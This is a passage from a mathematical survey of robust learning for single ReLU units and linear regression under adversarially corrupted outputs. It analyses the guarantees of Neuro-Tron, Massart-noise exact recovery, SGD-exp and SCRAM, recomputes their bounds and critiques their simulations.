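where σ′ is the slope of the leaky ReLU, equal to 1 for an active unit and α for an inactive one. The direction of an SGD step therefore depends on which units the current weights activate, and wrong weights activate the wrong units. Neuro-Tron replaces all of this with one matrix that never changes. The natural choice is M = Ā, which amounts to treating every unit as active. For a single ReLU unit, with M equal to the identity, the update is GLM-Tron's, computed on small random batches.

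Treating inactive units as active should distort the update, and for a single input it does. Over a pair of inputs x and −x the distortion cancels. Write z for wᵀA_i x. Unit i outputs σ(z) at x and σ(−z) at −x. Neuro-Tron multiplies the first output by Mx and the second by −Mx, so the sum over the pair depends only on the difference

σ(z) − σ(−z) = (1 + α)z.

This holds whether z is positive or negative, and the right-hand side is linear in w. If H is the average of xxᵀ over the input distribution, the average step on clean data is therefore

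s · ((1 + α)/2) · MHĀᵀ(w* − w_t).

A linear model would give the same average step, apart from the factor (1 + α)/2. In the 2020 version of their paper, Karmakar and colleagues credit the underlying identity to Goel, Klivans and Meka, who studied convolutional layers without an attacker.

Without symmetry, the algorithm can move away from the true weight even on clean data. Consider a network with one weight and two ReLU units, where A₁ = 2, A₂ = −1 and M = 1. For positive w, it outputs w at x = +1 and w/2 at x = −1. Suppose w is too small, so both predictions are too low. The examples at +1 raise w. The examples at −1 lower it by half as much, because Neuro-Tron multiplies the positive gap by a negative input. On average, w rises toward its true value if both inputs are equally common, but falls if four in five inputs are −1. SGD would raise w at both inputs, because it accounts for which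 unit is active.

The symmetry assumption excludes a lot of real data. A car's age and mileage are never negative, and subtracting the average from a lopsided distribution does not make it symmetric.

### The guarantee

The theorem uses three quantities, two of which have the same names as in the guarantee for the thresholded algorithm but slightly different definitions:

- λ₁ is the smallest eigenvalue of ĀHMᵀ. It measures how strongly clean data pull the weights towards w* in the direction where the pull is weakest. (The proof treats this matrix as symmetric, which is correct if M = Ā.)
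- λ₂ is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector.
- β₁ is the average of β(x)·‖x‖ over all inputs, including those where the true output is zero.

The input distribution must be symmetric, the average of ‖x‖⁴ must be finite, and λ₁ must be positive.

Without an attack (θ* = 0), Neuro-Tron recovers w* exactly in the limit, and the number of steps grows with the same logarithm as for the thresholded algorithm.

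The constant in front of this logarithm can be large. For one ReLU unit with 100 independent standard normal inputs, one example per step, a starting distance of 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the theorem's bound is about 470,000 steps at the best step size it allows. Karmakar and colleagues note that larger batches allow larger steps, but in this example even an unlimited batch would increase the allowed step size by only 2 per cent. Most of the 470,000 steps come from a loose inequality in the proof. If r = w_t − w* is the error in the weights, the error in a prediction is at most |rᵀx|. The proof replaces this with ‖r‖·‖x‖, which is typically about ten times larger for 100 normal inputs. Averaging (rᵀx)²‖x‖² directly reduces the bound to about 4,700 steps, and a batch size of 16 then reduces it to about 300.

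With an attack, the guarantee depends on the constant

c = (1 + α)λ₁/(β₁λ₂) − 1.

If c is positive, Neuro-Tron again comes within ε of w* with probability at least 1 − δ after a logarithmic number of steps, where ε is now tied to the attack by

ε² = θ*²/(δc).

More frequent attacks raise β₁, which lowers c and increases the error. As with the thresholded algorithm, more data do not reduce the error below this level.

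Neuro-Tron's advantage over the thresholded algorithm is that λ₁ does not depend on θ*, so large distortions don't reduce the information the learner is guaranteed. The learner also doesn't need to know θ* to set a threshold, although the step size in the theorem depends on β₁, which a real learner would have to guess. But the attacker can now do harm at inputs where the true output is zero.

The one-weight ReLU example shows both effects. Let θ* be 0.5 again, and let β be 0.3 at both inputs. Whenever the attacker can change an output, he subtracts 0.5 at x = +1 and adds 0.5 at x = −1. The thresholded algorithm discards every example at −1 and settles near 1.85, the mean output at +1. Neuro-Tron also uses the false outputs at −1, which push w down by the same amount again, so it settles near 1.7. Since c is 2.33, the part of the theorem's error that doesn't depend on δ, θ*/√c, is 0.33, compared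 with an actual error of 0.3.

### Why the constant contains a −1

The proof follows the same pattern as the proof for one unit, and the lemma that converts the recursion into a number of steps also appears in Karmakar and Mukherjee. In one step, the average squared distance to w* changes by at most

−s(1 + α)λ₁‖r‖² + 2sβ₁λ₂θ*‖r‖ + a term of order s².

The first part is the pull towards w* and the second is the attacker's push. To combine them, Karmakar and colleagues use the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, 2θ*‖r‖ ≤ θ*² + ‖r‖². The bound then becomes

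−s((1 + α)λ₁ − β₁λ₂)‖r‖² + sβ₁λ₂θ*² + a term of order s².

For small steps, the two remaining parts balance at ‖r‖² = θ*²/c. The −1 in c comes from the ‖r‖² on the right-hand side of the inequality, which cancels part of the pull. If β₁λ₂ is larger than (1 + α)λ₁, no pull remains and the theorem gives no guarantee.

This inequality adds the square of an output to the square of a weight, so its strength depends on the units in which the learner measures them. A weighted version, 2θ*‖r‖ ≤ Kθ*² + ‖r‖²/K, is true for every positive K and avoids the problem. Putting it into the proof and choosing the best K, which is 2β₁λ₂/((1 + α)λ₁), gives the limit

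ε√δ = 2λ₂β₁θ*/((1 + α)λ₁).

The learner can get arbitrarily close to this limit by taking small enough steps. The limit never exceeds the published one, equals it when c = 1, and applies even when c is negative. In the one-weight example, the limit is 0.3, which is exactly the damage the attacker does.

The published theorem leads to the same formula if the learner chooses its units well. Karmakar and colleagues remark that someone who expects frequent attacks can multiply the inputs by a positive factor, which raises the largest β the theorem allows by the same factor. Suppose the learner multiplies every input by ρ. The outputs haven't changed, so the true weights are now w*/ρ, and an error in them has to be multiplied by ρ to return to the original units. The quantity c + 1 also grows by the factor ρ. In the original units, the theorem's error is then

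ρθ*/√(δ(ρ(c + 1) − 1)).

This is smallest at ρ = 2/(c + 1), where it equals the limit from the weighted inequality. The requirement that c be positive is therefore only a matter of units. Karmakar and colleagues say that their guarantee holds for any probability of attack. This is true if the learner may rescale the inputs, though it seems to conflict with the requirement on c.

### One ReLU unit with 100 inputs

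In one example, a single ReLU unit receives input vectors with 100 independent standard normal coordinates, M is the identity, θ* = 0.25, δ = 0.1, and β is the same for every input vector. Then λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, and β₁ is about 9.98β because the input vectors have an average length of 9.98. The published theorem requires β to be below about 0.100 in this case.

To judge the errors in the table below, suppose w* has length 1. The linear part w*ᵀx then has a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of zero, made without using the data, would have an error of 1.

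| β | ε from the published theorem | ε from the weighted inequality | ε from the weighted inequality, counting the push in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.079 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.063 |
| 0.09 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | none | 3.2 | 0.25 |

The published guarantee is of little use when more than a few per cent of the examples are attacked. Changing the inequality helps when attacks are rare, because the error then falls in proportion to β instead of √β, but it makes no difference at β = 0.05.

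The last column comes from a more careful estimate of the attacker's push. The attacker moves the weights by making distortions that correlate with the input in some direction. What matters is therefore the average of |uᵀx| for a direction u of length 1, which for standard normal inputs is about 0.80 however many inputs there are. The proof uses the average of ‖x‖ instead, which grows with the square root of the number of inputs. With the smaller figure, the limit becomes

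ε√δ = 1.6βθ*.

An attacker can reach this limit by adding θ* to each output he can corrupt when the first entry of x is positive, and subtracting θ* when it is negative. With small steps, Neuro-Tron's first weight then settles 1.6βθ* too high, an error of 0.02 at β = 0.05. The last column lists 0.063 for this case because Markov's inequality multiplies the bound by 1/√δ.

Karmakar and colleagues call their guarantee nearly optimal in the worst case, because an attacker who always acts can again imitate another set of weights. But the error from imitation can be much smaller than the guaranteed bound. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 10 in 100 dimensions, imitation causes an error of 0.1θ*, while the attacker who looks only at the first entry can move Neuro-Tron's weights by 1.6θ*.

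They also ask when the trained unit's average squared prediction error will be below θ*², the square of the attacker's largest change to an output. In this example, their condition requires β to be below about 0.0001, or one corrupted example in ten thousand. This limit is also much too strict, because they bound the squared prediction error by ‖r‖²‖x‖², which averages 100‖r‖². For standard normal inputs, the average of (rᵀx)² is just ‖r‖², so it is enough for ε to be below θ*. The theorem's own ε meets this condition when β is below about 0.009, and the ε in the last column of the table meets it when β is below about 0.2.

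### Overlapping filters

The sensor network with ten overlapping pairs is more vulnerable than a single unit. Suppose its 11 readings are independent and standard normal, and the learner uses M = Ā. If w₁ rises and w₂ falls by the same amount, the values entering the ten units change in proportion to x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃, and so on up to x₁₀ − x₁₁. The intermediate terms cancel when these differences are added, leaving x₁ − x₁₁. On average, Neuro-Tron learns only from the linear part of the network, where a large change of this kind to the filter has a small effect.

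An attacker can exploit this by adding θ* when x₁ is larger than x₁₁ and subtracting it otherwise. With small steps, the learned filter settles 16βθ* away from the true one, which is ten times the error for a single unit. At β = 0.05 and θ* = 0.25, the error is 0.2. Because the ReLUs respond to each difference separately, the network's outputs contain more information about the filter than Neuro-Tron's average step uses.

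### Larger outer weights

Karmakar and colleagues extend the theorem to networks that multiply each unit's output by a fixed, known number before averaging. These numbers are called outer weights. If all of them equal Q and M stays the same, λ₁ grows by the factor Q, and the guaranteed error becomes

ε = θ*/√(δ(Q(c + 1) − 1)).

In the example above, with one ReLU unit and β = 0.05, raising Q from 1 to 4 lowers the error from 0.79 to 0.30. By this formula, doubling Q is enough to offset an attacker who acts twice as often, and quadrupling it is enough to offset distortions twice as large. In the version with the weighted inequality, doubling Q is enough in either case. Karmakar and colleagues call raising Q a defence and support the claim with a simulation in which larger outer weights improved recovery.

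Larger outer weights help only if the true outputs grow while the attacker's bound stays the same. A lie of up to £500 does less harm to the car company's model if the cars are worth £20,000 than if they are worth £2,000, but the company can't choose what its cars are worth. If it gives its model larger outer weights and trains on the same prices, the filter that fits them shrinks by the same factor, and the limit on the error relative to the filter doesn't change. If it multiplies all the recorded prices by four, it also multiplies the lies by four. Larger outer weights protect a learner who can enlarge the outputs before the attacker reaches them, such as an engineer who amplifies a sensor's signal before sending it down a line where someone can add a limited disturbance.

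### Simulations

Karmakar and colleagues tested Neuro-Tron on simulated networks with ten ReLU units and a filter of 25 entries, training on batches of 16. They built the A_i from random matrices so that their average was M, so these networks were not convolutions. The eight setups combine four input distributions with two kinds of experiment:

| Distribution of each input entry | Number of inputs | Step size |
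|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Normal, variance 9 | 50 | 0.00005 |
| Laplace, scale 2 | 50 | 0.00005 |

For each distribution, one experiment kept β at 0.5 and varied θ* from 0 to 4, and the other kept θ* at 0.25 and varied β from 0.005 to 0.9. Without an attack, the final error was around 10⁻¹⁴, close to the limits of ordinary computer arithmetic. With an attack, the error increased with both θ* and β. In the comparisons with SGD, Neuro-Tron reached a lower error and reached it faster.

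These results support the claim that Neuro-Tron recovers the filter from clean data, but they are much weaker evidence that it resists an attacker. As in the single-unit simulations, the attacker alternates between adding and subtracting θ*, which doesn't bias Neuro-Tron. Even adding θ* at every opportunity would leave the average step unchanged, because the inputs average to zero. The errors in the simulations come from random fluctuations, which would shrink if the learner took smaller steps, whereas the theorem's error floor is for an attacker whose distortions vary with the inputs. Karmakar and colleagues also say that they did not explicitly check whether the simulated attacks met the theorem's conditions.

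The comparison with SGD may not be entirely fair either. Karmakar and colleagues list one step size for each setup and say that they ran SGD "similarly", which suggests that both algorithms used the same step size. With symmetric inputs, each ReLU is inactive half the time and then contributes nothing to an SGD step, while Neuro-Tron treats it as active. SGD therefore tends to take smaller steps. Doubling M would also double Neuro-Tron's steps without affecting the network or SGD. Larger steps could explain why Neuro-Tron converged faster. They do not explain its lower error as easily, since larger steps normally cause larger fluctuations, unless SGD was still improving when the runs ended. Tuning each algorithm's step size separately would settle the question. Karmakar and colleagues have no proof that Neuro-Tron is better and leave this as an open problem.

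The most surprising result is for Student's t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. Very large inputs are common enough there that the average of ‖x‖⁴ is infinite, so the theorem does not apply. Neuro-Tron still recovered the filter about as accurately as it did with the other distributions, and again did better than SGD. The proof requires a finite fourth moment because it tracks the average squared distance to w*, which rare, enormous inputs can make infinite after a single step. Most individual runs may still go well because no such input is drawn. A proof that tracked the typical distance instead of the average might cover these distributions, perhaps with a cap on the size of each step.

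### Stronger attackers and open questions

The guarantee depends heavily on clean inputs and bounded distortions. In a batch of b examples, one distortion ξ changes the weights by (s/b)·ξ·Mx. The attacker controls only ξ, so he can't choose the direction Mx or make the change larger than (s/b)·θ*·‖Mx‖. If he could also choose x, he could push the weights in any direction, as long as M has full rank. *Inverting gradient attacks makes powerful data poisoning* describes an attack on ordinary neural networks that uses this kind of freedom. The attacker works out a harmful gradient and then constructs data points that produce it. Poisoning as little as 1 per cent of the data this way can make a network perform no better than random guessing.

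Karmakar and colleagues list corrupted inputs, non-additive distortions, deeper networks, and inputs with fewer finite moments among their open questions. For deeper networks, they suggest building on Wang and colleagues' analysis of very wide networks, or on results about ordinary gradient descent that don't require unrealistic widths.

They also ask how the best achievable accuracy depends on the probability of attack. Neuro-Tron and the thresholded algorithm both build on squared loss, so some of Neuro-Tron's error may be avoidable when β(x) is below one half, as it was for the thresholded algorithm.

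## Exact recovery of one ReLU unit under Massart noise

The thresholded algorithm and Neuro-Tron both end with an error that more data cannot remove. For a single ReLU unit, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that this error can be avoided if β(x) stays below one half at every input. Their algorithm recovers w* exactly, even if the attacker sees the whole sample before replacing outputs with arbitrary numbers. However, it needs many more examples, and its guarantee assumes that the uncorrupted outputs contain no noise.

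### The theorem

Let d be the number of entries in each input and η the limit on β(x). The theorem puts two conditions on the inputs, known as anti-concentration conditions:

- For every non-zero w, at least a share λ of the inputs satisfies wᵀx ≥ 0. The inputs therefore surround the origin, and none of the possible units is inactive everywhere.
- Among the inputs with wᵀx ≥ 0, at least a share ρ satisfies rᵀx ≠ 0, whatever the non-zero vector r. The inputs on one side of the origin therefore never all lie in a single hyperplane through it.

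The algorithm then returns w* with probability at least 0.9 from a number of examples of order

d³ / (ρλ²(1 − 2η)²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The running time is polynomial in d, 1/ρ, 1/λ, 1/(1 − 2η) and b, the number of binary digits needed to write down the inputs and parameters. The theorem doesn't give the exponents. A learner who wants a higher probability of success can repeat the procedure on fresh data and take the most common answer, because all successful runs return the same vector.

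The formula for the sample size does not include the size of the distortions or the lengths of the inputs. For standard normal inputs, λ is ½ and ρ is 1. If each input has 100 entries, the formula gives 25 million examples at η = 0.3 and 400 million at η = 0.45, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### What the conditions exclude

Without the first condition, w* and 2w* may both produce zero on every input, as described earlier. The second condition requires more than inputs that point in every direction. Suppose the only inputs are (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and w* = (2, 0). The true outputs are 2, 0 and 0. The weights (2, 1) give the same three outputs, so no learner can determine the second weight. If the rule were linear, its outputs at the last two inputs would determine the second weight.

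Both conditions must hold for every w because the learner doesn't know w*. If either fails, some values of w* can't be recovered, though others may be.

Like Neuro-Tron's symmetry assumption, the first condition rules out a lot of ordinary data. If every entry is positive, a unit with only negative weights is never active, so λ is 0. λ is also 0 if one entry is always 1, the usual way to give a model an intercept. Subtracting each entry's average would center the inputs at the origin, but the unit would then generally need an intercept. But if all the true prices are positive, the ReLU has no effect, and the company can treat the problem as linear regression.

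When the conditions fail, a learner might settle for good predictions. Diakonikolas and his co-authors have an algorithm that still achieves this for linear rules, but they suspected that the same task was computationally hard for a ReLU. *SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Single Neurons with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) gives strong evidence that they were right. It studies statistical-query algorithms, which query approximate averages over the data distribution instead of using individual examples. Many standard learning methods can work this way. The paper proves that, with η = 1/3 and no condition on the inputs, such an algorithm needs either more than polynomially many queries or extremely precise answers to bring its squared error below 1/poly(log d). This holds even when the best ReLU unit has a far smaller error and the learner may return any function.

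### Why ordinary fitting fails

Least squares has no protection against unbounded distortions, as the one-weight example showed. Least absolute deviations is more robust, but the influence of each training example is still proportional to the length of its input.

Suppose a ReLU unit with one weight, equal to 2, is active at 60 inputs in the sample: 57 equal to 1 and three equal to 100. With β = 0.3, there is about a 22 per cent chance that the attacker gets at least two of the three long inputs. If he gets exactly two and answers 3x at both, the sum of absolute errors for positive w is

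157 × |w − 2| + 200 × |w − 3|,

even if every other output is honest. Its minimum is at w = 3, so two false outputs outweigh 58 honest ones.

The learner can prevent this by dividing each input and its output by the input's length. For a ReLU unit, dividing x by a positive number divides the true output by the same number, so uncorrupted examples still fit the true model. The sum becomes 58 × |w − 2| + 2 × |w − 3|, which is again smallest at w = 2.

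When inputs have more than one entry, giving them equal lengths is not enough. If most inputs point in nearly the same direction, only a few examples determine the weights in the other directions, and the attacker may control most of those few. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore apply a linear map A to the inputs before dividing by their lengths. They choose A so that the resulting vectors x̃ vary equally in every direction, which means the average of (pᵀx̃)² is 1/d for every unit vector p. This condition is called radial isotropy, and it only needs to hold approximately. The map changes the true weights from w* to A⁻¹w*, which the learner can convert back.

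For a linear rule, the learner can rescale the data once and then minimise the absolute error. For a ReLU unit, only the examples where the current candidate is active matter, and these may be badly unbalanced even when the whole sample is balanced. The learner therefore has to rescale again for every new candidate, which changes the loss each time, so there is no single function to minimise.

### The search for w*

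Diakonikolas and colleagues instead use the ellipsoid method, which encloses the unknown point in a region and repeatedly shrinks that region. The learner starts with an ellipsoid large enough to contain w* and repeats the following steps.

1. It takes the centre w₀ of the ellipsoid as its candidate and stops if w₀ already explains the data.
2. It keeps only the examples with w₀ᵀx ≥ 0.
3. It rescales the kept examples so that their inputs are in radially isotropic position.
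4. For each kept example, it notes whether the prediction w₀ᵀx is above or below the observed output. It averages the rescaled inputs, counting those with high predictions as positive and those with low predictions as negative. Call this average g.
5. It cuts the ellipsoid in two through w₀, at right angles to A⁻¹g, and discards the half on the side towards which A⁻¹g points. It then encloses the other half in a new, smaller ellipsoid.

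The cut works because the candidate's prediction error on an uncorrupted example always has the correct sign. Let r = w₀ − w*. If the candidate's prediction at a kept example is higher than the uncorrupted output, then rᵀx is positive, and if it is lower, rᵀx is negative. This includes examples whose true output is 0, which the thresholded algorithm discards. In the rescaled coordinates, an uncorrupted example therefore adds |rᵀx̃| to the evidence for the correct side, while a corrupted one can subtract at most |rᵀx̃|. The size of the corruption has no effect, since the learner uses only the sign of the difference between the prediction and the observed output. The cut keeps w* as long as the total of |rᵀx̃| is larger over the uncorrupted examples than over the corrupted ones.

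Each cut shrinks the ellipsoid's volume but leaves a small ball around w* untouched, so after a polynomial number of rounds one of the candidates must fall inside the ball. Because the parameters have a limited number of binary digits, the ball is too small to contain any other possible parameter vector, and the learner can identify w* exactly. If more than a k/d share of the kept inputs lies in some k-dimensional subspace, radial isotropy may be impossible, so the algorithm handles that subspace before the remaining directions.

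The stopping test in the published pseudocode can accept a wrong candidate, because it only requires the candidate to match at least half of all the outputs. If 60 per cent of the true outputs are 0 and the attacker does not corrupt them, 2w* matches all of them and passes. The test avoids this error if it counts matches only among the inputs where the candidate is active, at least when no hyperplane through the origin contains a noticeable share of the inputs.

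The sample size contains the factor d³ because the uncorrupted examples must outweigh the corrupted ones in every direction r at once. After rescaling, |rᵀx̃| is at most ‖r‖, but its average may be as low as about ‖r‖/(2d). The expected margin in favor of the uncorrupted examples is 1 − 2η times that average. Estimating averages to within ε‖r‖ for all r at once takes about d/ε² examples. Setting ε to about (1 − 2η)/d gives d³/(1 − 2η)², and the factor λ² allows for candidates that are active on only a small share of the inputs. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the average of |rᵀx̃| is about 0.8‖r‖/√d, and the same reasoning suggests a sample size of order d² instead.

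### Experiments

Diakonikolas and colleagues first tested the rescaling on a linear rule with 30 weights. Half of the inputs lay close to (1, 0, …, 0). The second group, which made up the other half, lay near points with one entry equal to 30 and the rest equal to 0, and the 30 was equally likely to be in any position. The true weights were 10 for the second entry and 1 for all the others. The attacker reversed the sign of an output with probability η, but only in the second group. Each measurement used 200 trials, and the main comparison used 120 examples per trial.

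This design makes the effect of the rescaling easy to see. A sample of 120 examples has about 60 near inputs, all with uncorrupted outputs, and about two far inputs for each entry. The table gives the sum of the absolute values of the second entries in each group, which measures how strongly that group influences the second weight under least absolute deviations.

| Treatment of the inputs | 60 near inputs | Two far inputs |
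|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 60 |
| Division by length | 1.6 | 2 |
| Radial isotropy | about 9 | 2 |

Without treatment, least absolute deviations gets a weight wrong whenever the corrupted far inputs for that entry outnumber the uncorrupted ones. At η = 0.25, this happens for at least one entry in about 98 per cent of samples. After division by length, an error requires the corrupted inputs to outnumber the uncorrupted ones by two, which still happens in about half of the samples. Radial isotropy raises this margin to about nine. In the experiment, it recovered the exact weights more reliably than the other two treatments as the noise rate increased, and needed fewer examples.

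For the ReLU unit, Diakonikolas and colleagues used the same input distribution and true weights, 240 examples and η = 0.4. They replaced the ellipsoid method with gradient descent on the absolute error, rescaling the active examples at every step. Radial isotropy again gave the best results. But this experiment provides little evidence about ReLU units, because w*ᵀx is positive for about 99.8 per cent of inputs, and a typical sample contains at most one input where the true output is 0. The inputs also don't surround the origin as the theorem requires, since fewer than one in ten million has entries with a negative sum.

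The real-data test used a drug-discovery dataset with 3,084 training examples, 1,000 test examples and 410 entries per input. The attacker replaced an output y with −100y with probability η. Diakonikolas and colleagues fitted a linear rule instead of a ReLU and measured the share of test outputs within 2 of the rule's predictions. With very little noise, the rescaled method did slightly worse than plain least absolute deviations. At moderate and high noise rates, it did much better than least absolute deviations, least squares and ridge regression, even though they had tuned ridge regression on the clean data. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since real measurements don't fit a linear rule exactly and 410³ is about 69 million, far more than the number of training examples. The result suggests that rescaling is useful well outside the conditions of the proof.

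### Bounded distortions under the same theorem

If the attacker can change an output by at most θ*, and β(x) ≤ η < ½ at every input, the theorem still applies, because the Massart attacker can do everything this attacker can. The learner does not need to know θ*. The error floor of the thresholded algorithm and Neuro-Tron therefore comes from their reliance on squared loss, at least for a single unit attacked this way.

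In the earlier example with inputs on a square, exact recovery reduces the error to zero for any β below one half, given enough data. This holds even at θ* = 1, where the thresholded algorithm has no guarantee.

The theorem also covers an attacker who uses past data, although the published proof needs a small change. The proof assumes that the pairs of inputs and observed outputs are independent, which is false if the attacker studies the whole sample before acting. The fix is to count an example as corrupted whenever its coin flip permits an attack, even if the attacker leaves the output unchanged. This works because the coin flips and inputs are independent across examples, and unchanged outputs only help the learner.

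But the limit on β(x) is a serious restriction. If the dishonest worker prices 60 per cent of the vans, the theorem does not apply, even if he prices only one vehicle in twenty overall. Karmakar and Mukherjee's error floor depends instead on an average of β(x)‖x‖, so their guarantee still holds and may be useful if θ* is small.

The other important restriction is that honest outputs must be exact. Suppose 70 per cent of the repeated outputs at a single input are honest and 30 per cent are raised far above the true value. If the honest outputs are exact, the median of all the outputs is the true value. If they have normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the median is the 71st percentile of the honest outputs, about 0.57σ too high. The error still doesn't grow with θ*, but it no longer disappears with more data. An honest worker's car prices would vary, so the relevant comparison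 is between σ and the size of the lies that pass the spot check.

Bounding the distortions makes plain least absolute deviations less fragile. In the example with three inputs of 100, the attacker had to add 100 to an output to imitate a weight of 3. If θ* is 1, he can imitate a weight of at most 2.01.

Discarding outputs of θ* or less and then using a robust method for linear regression on the rest would combine the two approaches, but it removes the majority of uncorrupted outputs at some inputs. If the true output lies between 0 and θ*, the learner keeps an example only when the attacker has raised its output, so every kept example from that range is corrupted.

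### A faster method for well-behaved inputs

Jeong, Needell and Rebrova (2024), in *Stochastic gradient descent for streaming linear and rectified linear systems*, get close to exact recovery with a much simpler algorithm called SGD-exp. It uses each example once. If the unit is active at the current weights, so that w_tᵀx > 0, it updates them by

w_{t+1} = w_t + s_t · sign(v − w_tᵀx) · x,

and otherwise it leaves them alone. The step size s_t shrinks by the same factor at every step. This is stochastic gradient descent on the absolute error, and it relies on the same fact as the ellipsoid search: at an active input, an honest output always shows on which side the candidate is wrong.

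Jeong and her co-authors assume that the inputs have length 1 and vary equally in all directions, and that active and inactive inputs carry equal weight for every candidate, which is true of symmetric distributions. Write r for w_t − w* again. Over all inputs, the average of |rᵀx| is at least C‖r‖/√d for some constant C, and the active half accounts for half of it. If p is the corruption probability, one step changes the average squared distance to w* by at most

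−s_t(1 − 2p)C‖r‖/√d + s_t².

In the proof for the thresholded algorithm, the pull towards w* was proportional to ‖r‖² and the attacker's push to ‖r‖, so the push was stronger close to w*. Here both are proportional to ‖r‖, and the pull is stronger at every distance as long as p is below one half. Only the s_t² term stops the weights from getting closer to w*, and the learner can shrink it by reducing the step size. The distance to w* then falls at about the same rate as the step size.

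For any p below one half, the theorem gives an error of order

log T · exp(−cT(1 − 2p)² / (d log² T))

after T examples, where c is a constant and the factor in front also depends on p, d and the initial step size. Apart from logarithms, the number of examples grows in proportion to d instead of d³. Because the proof assumes the most harmful sign at every corrupted step, the attacker may use everything it has seen so far. The learner must know T in advance, as well as an upper bound on ‖w*‖ and on p, to choose the steps. It also has to start from non-zero weights, because at w = 0 the unit is inactive at every input and the printed update never moves.

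The constants in the proof are very large. For 100 normalized Gaussian entries and p = 0.3, they require roughly 8 billion examples to guarantee an error of 1 per cent of ‖w*‖ with probability 0.9. The error fell much faster in the simulations. With 100 entries and p = 0.4, Jeong and her co-authors used a step size that shrinks a hundredfold over about 150,000 examples, and the error decreased at a steady exponential rate. The attacker added large Gaussian noise to the outputs in one test and reversed their signs in the other. Sign reversal is easy to spot for a ReLU unit, because a true output is never negative.

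| | Karmakar and Mukherjee | Diakonikolas and colleagues | Jeong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption probability | any β(x) | at most η < ½ everywhere | at most p < ½ everywhere |
| Distortions | at most θ*, which the learner knows | unlimited | unlimited |
| Main condition on the inputs | enough variation where w*ᵀx > 2θ* | enough inputs on every side of the origin and off every hyperplane | symmetric, equal variation in all directions |
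| Error with unlimited data | limited by a floor that grows at least in proportion to θ* | zero | tends to zero |
| Growth of the sample with d | depends on the input distribution | d³ | d, apart from logarithms |

### Other kinds of output noise

Later work gives guarantees with usable constants for linear rules. In *Quantile Randomized Kaczmarz for Streaming Linear Systems with Massart Noise*, Battaglia, Cai and colleagues (2026) use each new example only if its output is not unusually far from the current prediction. With 1 per cent of outputs corrupted, 25 extra examples per step are enough to judge what is unusual over 20,000 steps. Their proof covers corruption rates up to about 7 per cent, and they do not treat ReLU units.

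A more powerful attacker chooses which outputs to corrupt. Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models*, give an efficient algorithm for this case when the inputs are Gaussian. The output may be any non-decreasing function of wᵀx that satisfies a mild condition on its size, and the learner need not know the function. The algorithm guarantees a squared error within a constant factor of the best possible on the corrupted data. If the attacker changes a share β of the outputs by θ*, that best error can be as large as βθ*², so the guarantee weakens as the distortions grow, unlike exact recovery under Massart noise.

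If the attacker can't see the inputs, the true function can be recovered to any desired accuracy even when more than half of the outputs are corrupted, as *Distribution-Independent Regression for Generalized Linear Models with Oblivious Corruptions* (2023) notes in its study of models that apply a known function to wᵀx. Jeong and her co-authors also allow any corruption probability below 1 if the distortions are independent of the inputs and equally likely to be positive or negative. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) studies Massart noise in models that also apply a known function to wᵀx, but whose outputs are only +1 or −1.

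### More than one unit

The proof of exact recovery does not carry over to the networks that Neuro-Tron trains, even though all their units share one weight vector. The proof requires every honest example to point towards w*, which can fail with two units. Take the earlier network with one weight and two ReLU units, where A₁ = 2 and A₂ = −1, and let the true weight be 2. At x = 1 the true output is 2, but a candidate weight of −1 gives 0.5, which is too low. Only the second unit is active at this candidate, and its output rises as the weight becomes more negative, so the honest example pushes the candidate away from 2.

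## Linear regression with randomly corrupted responses

The exact-recovery theorem for one ReLU unit assumes that uncorrupted outputs contain no noise and that the attacker corrupts fewer than half of the outputs (called responses in statistics) at every input. Results for linear rules relax these assumptions. Chen and colleagues allow ordinary noise in the uncorrupted outputs, and their attacker sees every input. *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm* (d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer, 2020) also allows noise and lets the attacker corrupt nearly all of the outputs, but the attacker must choose the distortions without seeing the inputs.

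### The same corruption rate with and without sight of the inputs

A one-weight example shows how much the attacker gains from seeing the inputs. Let x be +1 or −1 with equal chance, let the true rule be y = 2x, and let the attacker corrupt 80 per cent of the outputs at both inputs. If he can't see the inputs, he might add 100 every time. If he can, he might add 100x, which is a distortion of the same size that follows the input. Dividing an output by its input gives the weight that would explain it exactly:

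| The attacker adds | Explained by −98 | Explained by 2 | Explained by 102 | Least squares | Least absolute deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 100x | 0% | 20% | 80% | 82 | 102 |

When the distortion does not depend on x, the corrupted outputs pull the estimated weight up at one input and down at the other, and both methods recover the true weight given unlimited data. If the distortion does depend on x, the corrupted outputs are all consistent with a weight of 102, and more data only increases confidence in this wrong value.

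In a finite sample, the upward and downward pulls do not cancel exactly, so with 1,000 examples least squares is typically off by about 2.8 in the first case. Quadrupling the number of examples halves that error. Least absolute deviations returns exactly 2 unless one of the two corrupted groups makes up at least half of the sample, which practically never happens with 1,000 examples.

### Alternating between fitting and reweighting

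Chen and colleagues work with Huber contamination, which lets the attacker use the second strategy, so they have to assume that the corruption rate η is below one half. An uncorrupted output is w*ᵀx plus noise with mean zero and standard deviation about σ. The inputs may be any vectors of length at most 1, and w* has length at most R, so w*ᵀx lies between −R and R.

Chen and colleagues want an error that does not grow with R. Suppose honest workers' prices for the same car typically differ by £500, and the cars are worth up to £20,000. If the attacker prices one car in twenty, the model's error should depend on the £500, not the £20,000. When σ is about as large as R, least squares is already close to the best possible, so the problem is interesting only when σ is much smaller than R.

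Their algorithm, SCRAM (spectrally regularized alternating minimization), gives every example a weight a_t between 0 (discarded) and 1 (kept in full). It starts from w = 0 and alternates between two steps.

1. With w fixed, it chooses the a_t that make the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ a_t(y_t − wᵀx_t)², as small as possible.
2. With the a_t fixed, it finds the w of length at most R that minimises the same sum, which is weighted least squares.

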